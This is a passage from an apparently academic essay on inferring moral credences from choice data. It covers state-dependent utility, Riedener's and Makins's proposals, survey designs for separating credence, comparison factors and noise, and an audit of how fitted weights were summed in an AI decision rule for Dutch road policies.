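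Another example, well known among decision theorists, concerns Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Her death would make him more cautious, so a payment of x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has probability 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is 100, he prefers to bet on the event, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is 9, the figures are 0.9 and 1.5, and he prefers to bet on her death. The larger prize suggests that he thinks the event is more likely than her death, and the smaller prize suggests the opposite, so an observer can at least tell that the method has failed.

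The observer would have no such warning if money were worth half as much to Mr Smith after his wife's death, whatever the amount. Mr Smith would then bet exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of survival. Leonard Savage's theorem, the classic result on inferring beliefs from choices, gives a unique probability only if we assume that prizes have the same utility in every state of the world.

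Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point with currencies. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar is worth 100 yen if one event happens and 150 yen if another does, and one of the two must happen. An agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first event and winning a dollar in the second, and so also between winning 100 yen in the first and 150 yen in the second. If a dollar has the same utility to her in both events, she must think the events equally likely. But her preferences also fit the assumption that a yen has the same utility to her in both, and then she must give the first event a probability of 0.6.

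In general, suppose a person values an act at

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where pᵢ is the probability of state i and uᵢ is what the act is worth to her in that state. We can replace each pᵢ with any other positive probability qᵢ, and each uᵢ with (pᵢ / qᵢ) × uᵢ, without changing the value of any act.

In the invented case, one state is that the lives theory is true and the other is that the rules theory is true. The probabilities are then her credences, and the worth of an act in each state is k times its choiceworthiness. The sum above becomes her expected choiceworthiness. Replacing her credence of 0.6 in the lives theory with 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2 produces the other three people in the earlier table, who all give the same answers as she does.

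Savage's assumption of constant utility is much less helpful here. It is often reasonable to assume that money is worth the same to someone whether or not it rains. But if we assume that a unit of choiceworthiness is worth the same on utilitarianism as on a theory of duties, we are assuming a value for k, which is what is in dispute.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, had proposed axioms of this kind, which require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), their system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probabilities.

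Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, describe a related system that does guarantee a credence. In it, a person has two rankings. The first is of ordinary acts, whose results depend on which state occurs, and she judges for herself how likely each state is. The second is of lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, which specify the probability of each state. The two rankings must agree about prizes within any single state. The second ranking shows what prizes are worth to her in each state, and the first then shows how likely she thinks the states are.

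### What is unique in Riedener's theorems

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) applies this method to moral uncertainty. The book is about which options are better given a person's uncertainty between axiologies, which are theories of what is better than what. Three of its theorems differ in the judgments the person has to supply.

| Theorem | Rankings the person supplies | What the rankings determine |
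|---|---|---|
| Expected Value Theorem | Options that come with a stated probability for each theory | Every theory's values, up to one shared unit and one shared zero |
| Expected Value Theorem for Probabilities | The same, plus options judged in light of her actual uncertainty | One probability for each theory, and every theory's values up to one shared unit and one shared zero |
| Weighted Value Theorem | Only options judged in light of her actual uncertainty | A weighted value function for each theory, up to one shared unit and a separate zero for each theory |

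All three theorems assume that the theories' rankings and the person's own rankings satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility. For example, she must be able to compare any two options, and her rankings must not be circular. The theorems also assume a Pareto condition: if one option is at least as good as another on every theory she takes seriously, and better on some, then it is better overall. Someone who always follows her favourite theory is indifferent between two options whenever that theory ranks them equally, even if a rival theory ranks one higher. This violates the Pareto condition, so the theorems assign her no credences.

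In the Expected Value Theorem, the probabilities are part of each option, so the person's rankings can determine how the theories' values compare but not how much she believes each theory. To derive a credence, Riedener adds the person's rankings given her actual uncertainty, along with a consistency axiom. Under this axiom, if two options differ only in what happens when one theory is true, she must rank them the same way in both sets, unless she has ruled that theory out. On each theory, some options must also be better than others.

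The method requires asking the invented respondent one extra question: how many lives would offset a violation if the two theories were equally likely? She would answer five, and since the equal credences cancel, k = 5. With her actual credences, she is indifferent at three and a third lives. Dividing 5 by 3.33 gives odds of 1.5 in favour of the lives theory, or a credence of 0.6. The person whose credence is 0.9 would answer 30 to the extra question, although she gives the same answers to every ordinary dilemma.

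In Riedener's own example, someone considering becoming a vegan is sure that only welfare matters, but unsure whether animal welfare counts as much as human welfare or half as much. Suppose she thinks that a human death is equally bad on both views, and that risking two human deaths if the equal-weight view is true is as bad as risking one if the half-weight view is true. Her credence in the equal-weight view must then be half her credence in the other, so the credences are 1/3 and 2/3. If veganism would raise animal welfare by one unit and lower human welfare by 0.6, its expected value is 1/3 × (1 − 0.6) + 2/3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 1/15. She should therefore become a vegan, even though veganism has negative value on the view she finds more likely.

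Nobody faces real choices like these, in which a person dies only if a certain moral theory is true, so Riedener imagines a trustworthy demon who knows the true theory and has built a button that works this way. To make sense of stated probabilities, Riedener suggests imagining that God chose the true theory with a random quantum device. Hedden objects that he has few if any intuitions about which options are better under moral uncertainty. Riedener thinks most people have some, for example that an equal distribution is better than a grossly unequal one with marginally more welfare. That seems right for rough comparisons, but measuring a credence as precise as 0.6 requires precise answers to much stranger questions.

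The Weighted Value Theorem corresponds most closely to a coefficient fit. It doesn't divide a theory's weighted values into a credence and a value, and it doesn't use judgments under stated probabilities. Ordinary dilemmas don't supply such judgments, so an analyst can recover the products ck only up to a common factor, which in a softmax includes β. Riedener calls the corresponding view Weighted Value Maximisation and knows of nobody who has defended it.

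Even the theorem with a unique probability needs a definition to connect that probability to belief. Riedener defines a person's credence in a theory as the weight she gives it in her considered judgments about what is better under uncertainty. He uses judgments instead of preferences because a person may believe a moral theory without caring much about it. He does not claim that the theorem finds the credences a person really has, and denies that there are any.

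David Christensen objected to similar definitions in decision theory because beliefs affect much more than choices, including emotions. Riedener replies with a case in which someone's considered judgments favour one theory while her feelings and behaviour favour another. There may be no single correct answer to which theory she believes more, but her considered judgments are the better guide to what she ought to do. If so, asking survey respondents "What would you do?" may measure something different from asking the same respondents "Which option is better?"

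### Certitude and importance

Philosophers have had a similar argument about what moral judgments are. Michael Smith pointed out in 2002 that they vary in both certitude (how sure a person is that something is wrong) and importance (how wrong she takes it to be). Someone can be nearly certain that breaking a small promise is slightly wrong, and much less sure that eating meat is gravely wrong. By contrast, a desire varies only in strength at any one moment, though it can be more or less stable over time.

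Smith used this against non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. If the strength of the desire represents certitude, nothing is left to represent importance, and vice versa.

Expressivists, who hold a modern version of this view, have replied by giving moral judgments more structure. Michael Ridge analyses a moral judgment as an attitude and a belief. The person endorses a certain kind of ideal adviser and has a belief about what that adviser would want. Certitude is her confidence in the belief, and importance is how strongly the adviser would want it. This accounts for both, but does not as easily explain how she could doubt whether she has endorsed the right kind of adviser.

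Andrew Sepielli's reply builds on Mark Schroeder's idea that to think stealing is wrong is to be *for* blaming people who steal. How strongly a person is for blaming them can represent certitude, and how severe the blame is can represent importance. Julia Staffel agrees that expressivists can find an attitude that comes in suitable degrees, but thinks it is harder to show that these degrees should obey the rules of probability, as credences do. She explores expressivist versions of the usual arguments for those rules.

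A fitted coefficient is like the strength of a desire, because it is one number where a moral judgment needs two. But Smith's argument is about what a moral judgment consists of, and the analyst's problem would remain even if every expressivist reply succeeded. On Sepielli's account, for instance, there are two separate quantities in the respondent's mind, but the respondent's answers to dilemmas still depend only on their combination.

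### Desires on the supposition that a theory is true

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes to multiply each credence by a desire instead of by a theory's choiceworthiness. For each theory, the person asks how much she would desire an option supposing that the theory is true. The expected desirability of option A is then

ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A | T₁) + P(T₂) × d(A | T₂) + …

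where P(T₁) is her credence in the first theory and d(A | T₁) is how much she desires A on the supposition that it is true. Because all these desires belong to one person, Makins argues, they are already on a single scale. The rule also allows for people who care about things other than morality, as nearly everyone does.

Makins describes a lottery winner who has credence 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that favours family. The impartial theory assigns 1,000 to donating the money to a malaria charity and 10 to helping relatives. The family theory assigns them 40 and 60. The expected choiceworthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. Suppose that the impartial theory wouldn't move the winner much even if it were true, so that the winner's desire to donate would be only 30, and that the other figures stay the same. The totals become 36 for the charity and 40 for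 the relatives, so the relatives get the money. An analyst who used the theories' own numbers could explain this choice only by inferring a credence below 0.02 in the impartial theory.

Richard Bradley argues that it makes no sense to compare desires across different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that we make such comparisons with beliefs all the time. For example, we can ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. Bradley himself gives the example of wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. This reply seems to show that the comparisons are meaningful, though Makins admits that they can be difficult.

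If Makins is right, k can be a psychological fact about the respondent even if no moral fact settles how the theories compare. That is real progress in saying what a credence fit would measure, but it doesn't make k any easier to infer from choices. Mr Smith's desire for money on the supposition that his wife dies is also a psychological fact, and it is what prevented an observer from inferring his beliefs.

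### How much the analyst can report

The sceptics' answer that the fit contains no credence is also sensible for an analyst who knows nothing about k, but it goes too far if the analyst can defend even a rough comparison. Suppose the analyst has reason to think that the respondent treats a violation as equal to between 2 and 10 lives. The earlier formula for ranges, with k in place of R, then puts the respondent's credence in the lives theory between 0.38 and 0.75. This interval is wide, but it rules out the people with credences of 0.9 and 0.2.

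Part of the fit can therefore be a credence, relative to a stated comparison between the theories. An honest report would be "her credence in the lives theory is 0.60 if she counts one violation as five lives", which lets readers who prefer a different comparison work out their own figure. The report would still depend on the other conditions, of which the most open to doubt is that she adds up the theories' values.

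Another view is that only the product ck matters for action, so the analyst loses nothing by not separating the credence c from the comparison factor k. For an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness, this holds beyond the dilemmas in the questionnaire. Suppose the four people in the earlier table hear an argument that doubles the odds of the rules theory. All four should then require 6.67 lives to offset a violation instead of 3.33, whether they started with a credence of 0.9 or 0.2, because doubling the odds also doubles the ratio of the products. The value of looking for more moral evidence also depends on credences and comparison factors only through their products.

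The product alone does not determine how many lives a person would require to offset a violation once a new credence replaces the old one. If all four people came to think the two theories equally likely, the original respondent would require 5 lives, while the person with k = 30 would require 30. The product is also not enough to apply decision rules that use credences on their own, such as following the most probable theory or ignoring every theory below some minimum probability.

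We also can't judge from the product whether a person's beliefs are reasonable. This is Riedener's main reason for preferring a theory with separate credences to Weighted Value Maximisation. Suppose someone gives great weight to the view that only humans matter. We may want to say that she believes it more firmly than the evidence warrants, but we can't if her weight could equally come from a small credence in a version of the view on which human interests matter enormously.

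Even if the comparison factor is itself something the respondent believes, her answers can't distinguish a firm belief in a mild version of the rules theory from a weak belief in a severe one. Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) describes a way of counting theories that allows for such versions. Every ranking of outcomes then belongs to infinitely many axiologies, some with more inflated values than others, like Gustafsson's two versions of utilitarianism.

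## Further data that could separate the three

The invented respondent's two coefficients are too few to recover her credence in the lives theory, the comparison factor k for the rules theory and the inverse temperature β. The analyst needs further information that depends on these three quantities in a different way. The table lists six possible sources, roughly in order of cost.

| Extra data | What they can show | What stays open |
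|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | How consistent each person is | Credence, k and β |
| Choices that take effect only with some probability | Whether a rule applies to the choosing itself | Credence, k and β |
| Reported credences | k and β, if the reports are accurate | Whether they are accurate |
| Reports of indecision | Whether an even split hides a conflict | Credence, k and β |
| Answers before and after a moral argument | All three, if the argument changes only credences | Whether it changed anything else |
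| Outside anchors | All three, if the anchor uses one theory's own unit | Whether people can judge by such an anchor |

### Repeating questions

If the respondent answers the question about ten lives twice, and her two answers are independent, she gives the same answer both times with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79. The analyst could calculate this from the 0.88 alone. The four people with identical coefficients, whose β ranges from 0.33 to 1.5, would all repeat their answers at the same rate. Asking twice therefore measures how inconsistent someone is, but it can't show whether she is inconsistent because her β is low or because little is at stake for her.

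Asking the same question twice is more useful when the analyst pools many people. Suppose 62% of a sample would break the rule to save five lives. If each person has a 62% chance of breaking the rule each time they answer, independently of their other answer, two answers from the same person will agree 53% of the time. If 62% of people always break the rule and the rest never do, the two answers will always agree. People may remember their first answer, so it helps to wait before asking again and to reword the second question.

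### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

Some people object to choosing a forbidden act even if nothing comes of the choice. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, devised a way to detect this. A person picks an option, knowing that her choice will take effect with probability q. Otherwise a fixed outcome occurs, whatever she picked. If she cares only about outcomes, the value of picking option A is

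q × (value of A's outcome) + (1 − q) × (value of the fixed outcome)

The first term is multiplied by q and the second term is the same for every option, so the same option is best at every q above zero.

The theorem assumes only that she prefers one gamble to another whenever it gives her a better chance of doing well by her own ranking of outcomes. She need not maximise expected utility. Chen and Schonger (2022) prove it in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values*. If she picks A over B at one value of q, she must think A's outcome is at least as good as B's, because otherwise she would have preferred the gamble on B. The gamble on A is then at least as good at every other q.

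Someone who always puts duty first, and looks at outcomes only to break ties, wouldn't change her choice either. A change shows that a person trades duty off against outcomes, because lowering q makes the outcomes count for less but doesn't weaken a duty about choosing.

In the laboratory experiment, 71 participants decided how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders. They sealed their decisions in envelopes, and a public random draw determined whether the researchers opened an envelope or shredded it unread. The average donation was 25% when the chance of opening was 15/16 and 38% when it was 3/16. In an online experiment with 902 people, donations rose from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. The laboratory result is statistically weaker, since the regression was significant only at the 10% level. But in the online experiment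 the researchers could see decisions that never took effect, so some participants may have wanted to impress them.

Chen and Schonger tested two other explanations. A donor who wants the charity to receive a certain amount on average should give more as q falls if the charity otherwise gets nothing, and less if it otherwise gets everything. Donations rose as q fell in both versions. Laboratory participants also spent about as long deciding whatever the value of q, which counts against the idea that they stopped thinking when their choice hardly mattered.

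Response noise is harder to exclude. In a softmax, lowering q shrinks the differences in expected value between outcomes, just as lowering β would. Choices then spread more evenly over the options, which raises the average donation among donors who usually give about a quarter. Donations rose in both experiments. A more secure test would check whether the point of indifference moves, because shared noise does not move it.

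Suppose that under the invented respondent's rules theory, choosing to break the rule is wrong whether or not the choice takes effect. Her log odds of choosing to break it are then 0.3qn − 1, and at q = 0.5 she is indifferent at 6.67 lives instead of 3.33. If only violations that actually happen are wrong, her log odds are q × (0.3n − 1) and she stays indifferent at 3.33. The design can therefore distinguish these two versions of the theory. But it can't distinguish her from the other three people in the earlier table, who would shift in exactly the same way, and the strength of her duty motive, 2 on the common scale, is still the product of her credence of 0.4 and k = 5. Chen and Schonger estimate a trade-off parameter of 0.14 from the online data, but it isn't a credence, and the estimate depends on assuming that the loss from missing one's duty grows with the square of the shortfall.

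This result also matters for ordinary surveys, because answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't affect what happens. If the respondent answered as though her choice had a one in ten chance of taking effect, her coefficient per life would be 0.03, and the normalised weight on the lives theory would fall from 0.23 to 0.03.

Researchers who vary probabilities also need to check what probabilities participants believe. According to *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, participants mostly put the probability of a dilemma's outcomes below 100%, even when told that the outcomes "will" happen, and their estimates correlated with their choices. If the respondent gave every promised rescue an 80% chance of success, her coefficient per stated life would be 0.24.

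### Asking for credences

A researcher could recover all three quantities by asking the respondent for her credences. Suppose she reports 0.6 for the lives theory and 0.4 for the other. With k set to 1 for the lives theory, her coefficient per life is β × 0.6 = 0.3, so β = 0.5. Her coefficient per violation is 0.5 × 0.4 × k = 1.0, so k = 5 for the other theory.

Errors in reported credences cause errors in k, and they matter most near the ends of the scale. A reported credence of 0.7 in the lives theory would imply k = 7.8. Few people could reliably report the difference between 0.90 and 0.95, but those credences would imply k = 30 and k = 63.

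It is also unclear whether people have such credences to report. Theisen and Germar (2024), in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values*, tested whether people's uncertainty about moral values is distinct from their uncertainty about the facts of a case. Theisen (2024) describes the studies in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. In one, 265 people each described a moral question they were unsure about and rated statements about their uncertainty. The ratings formed three groups: lack of information, unclear consequences, and uncertainty about values. The same groups appeared when 402 other people each judged eight prewritten scenarios. Making the facts of a scenario less certain mainly raised the scores for factual uncertainty, and adding a conflict of values mainly raised the score for uncertainty about values. Each change also had a weaker effect on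 the other kind of score.

Jabarian (2023), in *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, also concludes from survey work that uncertainty about values is an empirical fact. Jabarian developed the survey using focus groups of US citizens and interviews with policymakers.

Together these studies make it hard to dismiss moral uncertainty as something philosophers invented, but they don't show that it takes the form of a number attached to a theory. *Moral Bayesianism* points out that many philosophers assume, sometimes only implicitly, that degrees of certainty in moral judgments have the structure of probabilities.

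When Theisen asked participants what it meant to be unsure about a moral issue, few described uncertainty about an objective moral fact. In the first study, most chose a description of mixed feelings. In the second, which offered revised descriptions, more than two thirds of the answers were about the participants' own values or those of their culture. People also seemed to be unsure mainly about how much one moral requirement matters relative to another, and less about which of several claims is true. Theisen therefore advises researchers to be wary of asking about moral uncertainty in percentages.

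A respondent who doesn't think in credences may answer a survey question about them by reporting how much each consideration influences her. If she thought in single lives and single violations, she would report the normalised weights, 0.23 and 0.77. The calculation above would return k = 1 for anyone who made this substitution, so an analyst who keeps finding k = 1 in those units should suspect that respondents are reporting influence instead of credence.

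The researcher can calculate k from one report, but needs a second to test the model. The second question could be how many lives a violation would be worth if the rules theory were certainly correct. If the respondent says five, her two reports imply that she is indifferent at 5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 3.33 lives, which matches her choices. If she says ten, they imply 6.67, so either one of the reports is wrong or she doesn't combine the theories by adding them up.

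Asking participants separately how certain they are would also help to explain compromises like those in Guzmán and colleagues' study of bombing civilians. Theisen notes that a person may choose a middle option because she is convinced it is right, or because she is unsure which extreme is right and wants to hedge. The fitted weights are the same in both cases.

### Letting people report indecision

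Most surveys of moral judgment make people choose. Flanigan and Si examined the transcripts of 20 interviews in which people talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 people showed them in at least two of the decisions.

Their model separately adds up the weighted strength of the considerations in favour of each option. If the sum of the two totals falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum passes the threshold but the totals differ by less than a set fraction of that sum, she is conflicted. Otherwise she has a preference.

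For the invented respondent, the case for breaking the rule has strength 0.6n and the case against it has strength 2. If the set fraction is a quarter, she is conflicted when three, four or five lives are at stake. She would be indifferent between two options that save the same number of people and break the same number of rules. Her reports would therefore distinguish conflict from indifference, both of which can produce an even split in forced choices.

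These reports still don't determine the respondent's credence. For the person with credence 0.9 and k = 30, the two cases have strengths 0.9n and 3. Both are one and a half times the respondent's, so their ratio is the same, and this person is also conflicted at three, four or five lives.

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person compared candidates described by five features, and they drew 40 sets of true weights at random. An algorithm picked the questions and estimated the weights with an ordinary logistic model. The simulated people resolved their indecision in one of three ways.

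| How undecided people choose | Average loss in value | Worst-case loss in value |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their highest-weighted feature that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favour the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. The errors in the weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. An analyst who only wants good decisions on average could accept errors of this size, but not one who reads the weights as facts about a person. For example, when people fell back on their highest-weighted feature, the fitted weight on that feature was too high in 38 of the 40 runs.

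Allowing people to report indecision also made learning faster. With moderate thresholds, the error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. After 100 forced choices, the error was still 0.16, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the logistic model assumes. When the algorithm discarded the undecided answers, the error was 0.34. "I can't decide" is informative because it places a person near the point where the considerations balance. Distinguishing conflict from indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning.

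Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option in order to avoid effort, and that the gain may be smaller if an algorithm doesn't choose the questions. The simulations also fix β at 10 and put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, so they show how quickly a researcher can learn the weights once the scale is set.

Questions about single dilemmas can miss some values altogether. Suppose someone must allocate one item today and another tomorrow between two people, one of them her relative. She cares mostly about each person getting one, but slightly prefers her relative. Equality alone gives her no reason to favour either person today, because it depends on who gets the item tomorrow. If she has to answer about one day at a time, her answers show only the slight preference. A model fitted to them would give family loyalty all the weight, and following it would mean giving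 the relative both items. Flanigan and Si also prove that no analysis of such one-at-a-time comparisons can recover the weight on a value of this kind, so a researcher would have to ask about whole policies.

### Fitting before and after an argument

Credences in two rival theories sum to 1, so if one rises, the other must fall by the same amount. A researcher could use this constraint by fitting the model before and after the respondent hears a moral argument.

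Write c for her credence in the lives theory before the argument and c′ for her credence afterwards. If β and k stay fixed, the coefficient on lives changes by the factor r₁ = c′ / c and the coefficient on violations by r₂ = (1 − c′) / (1 − c). The first equation gives c′ = r₁c. Substituting this into the second gives 1 − r₁c = r₂(1 − c), and therefore

c = (1 − r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)

Suppose the argument raises the respondent's credence in the lives theory from 0.6 to 0.75. Her coefficients change from 0.3 and 1.0 to 0.375 and 0.625, so the factors are 1.25 and 0.625. The formula gives 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, her original credence. The analyst can then find k and β as before.

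This argument doubles the odds of the lives theory from 1.5 to 3. Here is what the same doubling would do to the four people who started with identical coefficients.

| Credence before | Credence after | θ per life after | θ per violation after | Lives per violation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
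| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

The people now differ only in the overall size of their coefficients, which a change in β would also affect. If the argument also makes the respondent think harder and her β rises by 10%, the factors become 1.375 and 0.6875 and the formula returns a credence of 0.45. If her β falls by 10% because she is tired, the formula returns 0.78, and a 20% fall gives exactly 1.

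A change in k is just as damaging. Suppose the argument doesn't change the respondent's credences but persuades her that, if the rules theory is true, a violation is only half as bad as she had thought. The factors are then 1 and 0.5, and the formula returns 1 whatever her credence was. The argument therefore has to bear on which theory is true without changing how much is at stake under either theory, but many real arguments affect both the credences and the stakes.

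As a precaution, the same questions can include something the argument shouldn't affect, such as a small monetary cost to the respondent. If she cares about her money equally whichever theory is true, the coefficient on money doesn't depend on her credence, so any change in it reflects a change in β. If the coefficient rises by 10%, dividing both factors by 1.1 restores the estimate of 0.6. This correction fails if an argument for saving lives also makes her care less about money.

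### Outside anchors

Researchers who train reward models, which predict how people would rate an AI system's responses, face a similar problem of scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that estimate both the average quality of a response, r, and how much opinions of it vary, s. The probability that people prefer the first of two responses is

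Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can't fix the scale.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding labels that record whether each response passes a low threshold and a high one, in effect rating it bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. On a normal curve, this puts the average quality one s above the low threshold and exactly at the high one, so the average and s are both 1. A single threshold wouldn't be enough, because a response with a higher average and more variation could pass it equally often. Fang and colleagues prove that two are enough, and in their simulations the model recovered both quantities, while models trained on comparisons alone did not.

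The labels came from other reward models or from AI judges, and the thresholds were set at chosen points in the distribution of scores. The resulting scale is useful for comparing responses, but it is a convention taken from the model that supplied the labels.

The choice of anchor affects what an analyst can learn from a moral survey. Suppose the analyst asks whether breaking the rule to save n people is at least as good as saving one person without breaking any rule. Saving one person is worth 0.6 to the respondent, so her log odds of saying yes are 0.3n − 1 − 0.3. The person with credence 0.9 values it at 0.9, but her β is lower, so her log odds are the same and the analyst learns nothing new about credences from an everyday anchor like this.

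Suppose the reference point is instead the value that saving one person would have if the lives theory were certainly true. This is worth 1 on the common scale to both people. The respondent's log odds are then 0.3n − 1 − 0.5, and the other person's are 0.3n − 1 − 0.33. The last number in each is that person's β, and dividing 0.3 by it gives credences of 0.6 and 0.9. This reference point works because people have to judge a value on the supposition that a theory is true, and the theory of state-dependent utility requires the same kind of extra judgment. The question is strange, and the calculation assumes that people answer it no more noisily than the other questions.

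### Testing a design on simulated respondents

Before collecting any of these data, a researcher can generate answers from known values of credence, k and β, fit the model to them, and compare the estimates with those values. For logistic regression, a standard formula predicts the result for large samples. With 400 answers from the invented respondent, spread evenly over questions about one, two, five and ten lives, the estimated coefficients would be about 0.30 per life (standard error 0.04) and 1.00 per violation (standard error 0.18). The normalised weight would be 0.23 (standard error 0.02). The fit would recover the coefficients well, but it would not recover the credence of 0.6.

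A simulation can hide this problem if its respondents have many different credences but all have k = 5, and the fit also assumes k = 5. The fit will then recover the credences almost perfectly. The simulation should also vary k between respondents. If someone with credence 0.6 has k = 10, a fit that assumes k = 5 returns a credence of 0.43, and if she has k = 2, it returns 0.79. The best single test is to simulate the four people with identical coefficients. If the method gives all four the same credence, it can't measure credences.

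Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test whether their algorithm could recover known weights inside a softmax. When the simulated people answered exactly as the model assumed, and the algorithm kept asking questions until its estimates settled, the errors in the weights were negligible. The algorithm learned almost as fast when it also had to estimate the thresholds for indecision. But the simulated answers and the fit used the same β and feature scales, so the test supports the estimation method but is not evidence about whether a weight is a credence.

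Simulation can also show which designs work in theory but need too much data. The before-and-after formula is exact, but with 1,000 answers in each round, its estimate of the respondent's credence would have a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 would take nearly 19,000 answers in each round, even if her β never changed. No person would answer that many questions. A language model could, but holding its sampling temperature fixed wouldn't rule out other changes in noise. If an argument in the prompt changed the model's overall noise by a tenth, the estimated credence would be wrong by at least 0.15, however many answers the researcher collected.

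## Putting fitted weights into an AI system's decision rule

An AI system can decide as the invented respondent would using only her two coefficients, 0.3 per life and 1.0 per violation, without knowing her credence. Problems arise when a designer moves a fitted weight from the formula that produced it into another, usually the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. That rule treats a theory's credence and its values as separate inputs, but a fitted weight may already combine the two.

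### The Dutch road policies

The clearest published example is the study of 99 Dutch commuters, in which Martinho and colleagues went on to build a decision rule for an AI system. Each of the 16 policies raised or lowered vehicle tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The fitted model is a mixture, so the probability that a random commuter chooses a policy is

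P = 0.14 × P₁ + 0.65 × P₂ + 0.22 × P₃

where P₁ is the probability that a member of the first class chooses it. This formula adds up probabilities, so it needs no exchange rate between the classes. For the AI system, the researchers added up utilities instead:

V = 0.14 × V₁ + 0.65 × V₂ + 0.22 × V₃

They could treat V as expected choiceworthiness because they had redefined credence as a share of the population. But the commuters' answers don't support this second sum, because the model would fit them exactly as well if someone multiplied V₁ by ten before adding.

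Martinho and colleagues compared this "morally uncertain" system with a "morally certain" one that uses a single set of coefficients for everybody. The two systems rank the 16 policies identically. They then generated 5,000 pairs of policies with random levels of tax, time, injuries and deaths, and the systems chose differently in 85 pairs, or 1.7%. These were all near-ties, with utilities that differed by no more than about 0.15 under either system. In one of them, the certain system chose a policy that saved time and reduced injuries, while the uncertain system chose one that was safe but slow and expensive.

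The two systems agree so often because their coefficients are in nearly the same proportions. Utility in this study is linear, so weighting the classes by share and adding them up gives the uncertain system a single set of coefficients: −1.20 for tax, −0.60 for time, −1.43 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths. The certain system's coefficients are smaller, at −0.98 for tax, −0.52 for time, −1.11 for injuries and −0.79 for deaths. The uncertain system maximises a slightly different average and is no more hesitant than the certain one.

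When the systems disagree, Martinho and colleagues favour the uncertain one, partly because the three-class model fits the answers better even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The better fit is a good reason to think that commuters differ, but it doesn't justify adding up the classes' utilities in whatever units the software reports.

### An audit of the sum

Those units are each class's own response noise. The following audit is calculated from the published coefficients, but Martinho and colleagues did not carry it out.

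A class's influence on the ranking depends on its share and on how widely its utilities vary. The 16 policies combine the four attributes in every possible way, so the standard deviation of a class's utilities is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. For the class that cares only about tax, this is √(2.56² + 0.12² + 0.21² + 0.56²) = 2.63. A class's effective weight is its share multiplied by its standard deviation, rescaled so that the weights of all classes sum to 1.

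| Class | Share | Spread of utilities | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants lower tax | 0.14 | 2.63 | 0.15 |
| Wants all four reduced | 0.65 | 2.59 | 0.67 |
| Mostly wants shorter journeys | 0.22 | 2.16 | 0.19 |

The distortion is small because the three spreads happen to be similar, but a change in one class's noise could still alter the ranking. Policies 7 and 13 both lengthen journeys and reduce deaths. Policy 7 also raises tax and reduces injuries, while policy 13 lowers tax and increases injuries. Martinho and colleagues' supplement lists each class's utility for both policies.

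| Class | Share | Policy 7 | Policy 13 | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants lower tax | 0.1385 | −2.428 | 2.274 | −0.65 |
| Wants all four reduced | 0.6460 | 3.555 | 1.649 | 1.23 |
| Mostly wants shorter journeys | 0.2155 | −0.395 | 0.155 | −0.12 |
| Total | 1 | 1.875 | 1.414 | 0.46 |

Policy 7 is ahead by 0.46. Now suppose the members of the tax class had answered half as noisily. All their coefficients would double, and the sum of the last column would become

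−1.30 + 1.23 − 0.12 = −0.19

Policy 13 would therefore overtake policy 7, although no share has changed and every class still ranks the policies as before. Three of the other 119 pairs among the 16 policies would also change order, and in each pair the lower-tax policy would move up.

Members of this class look at one attribute, and it is easier to be consistent about one attribute than about four. This is a simpler explanation for their steady answers than that they care more. Someone might still defend this result by arguing that people who answer more steadily care more, but that would make noise the common unit of value.

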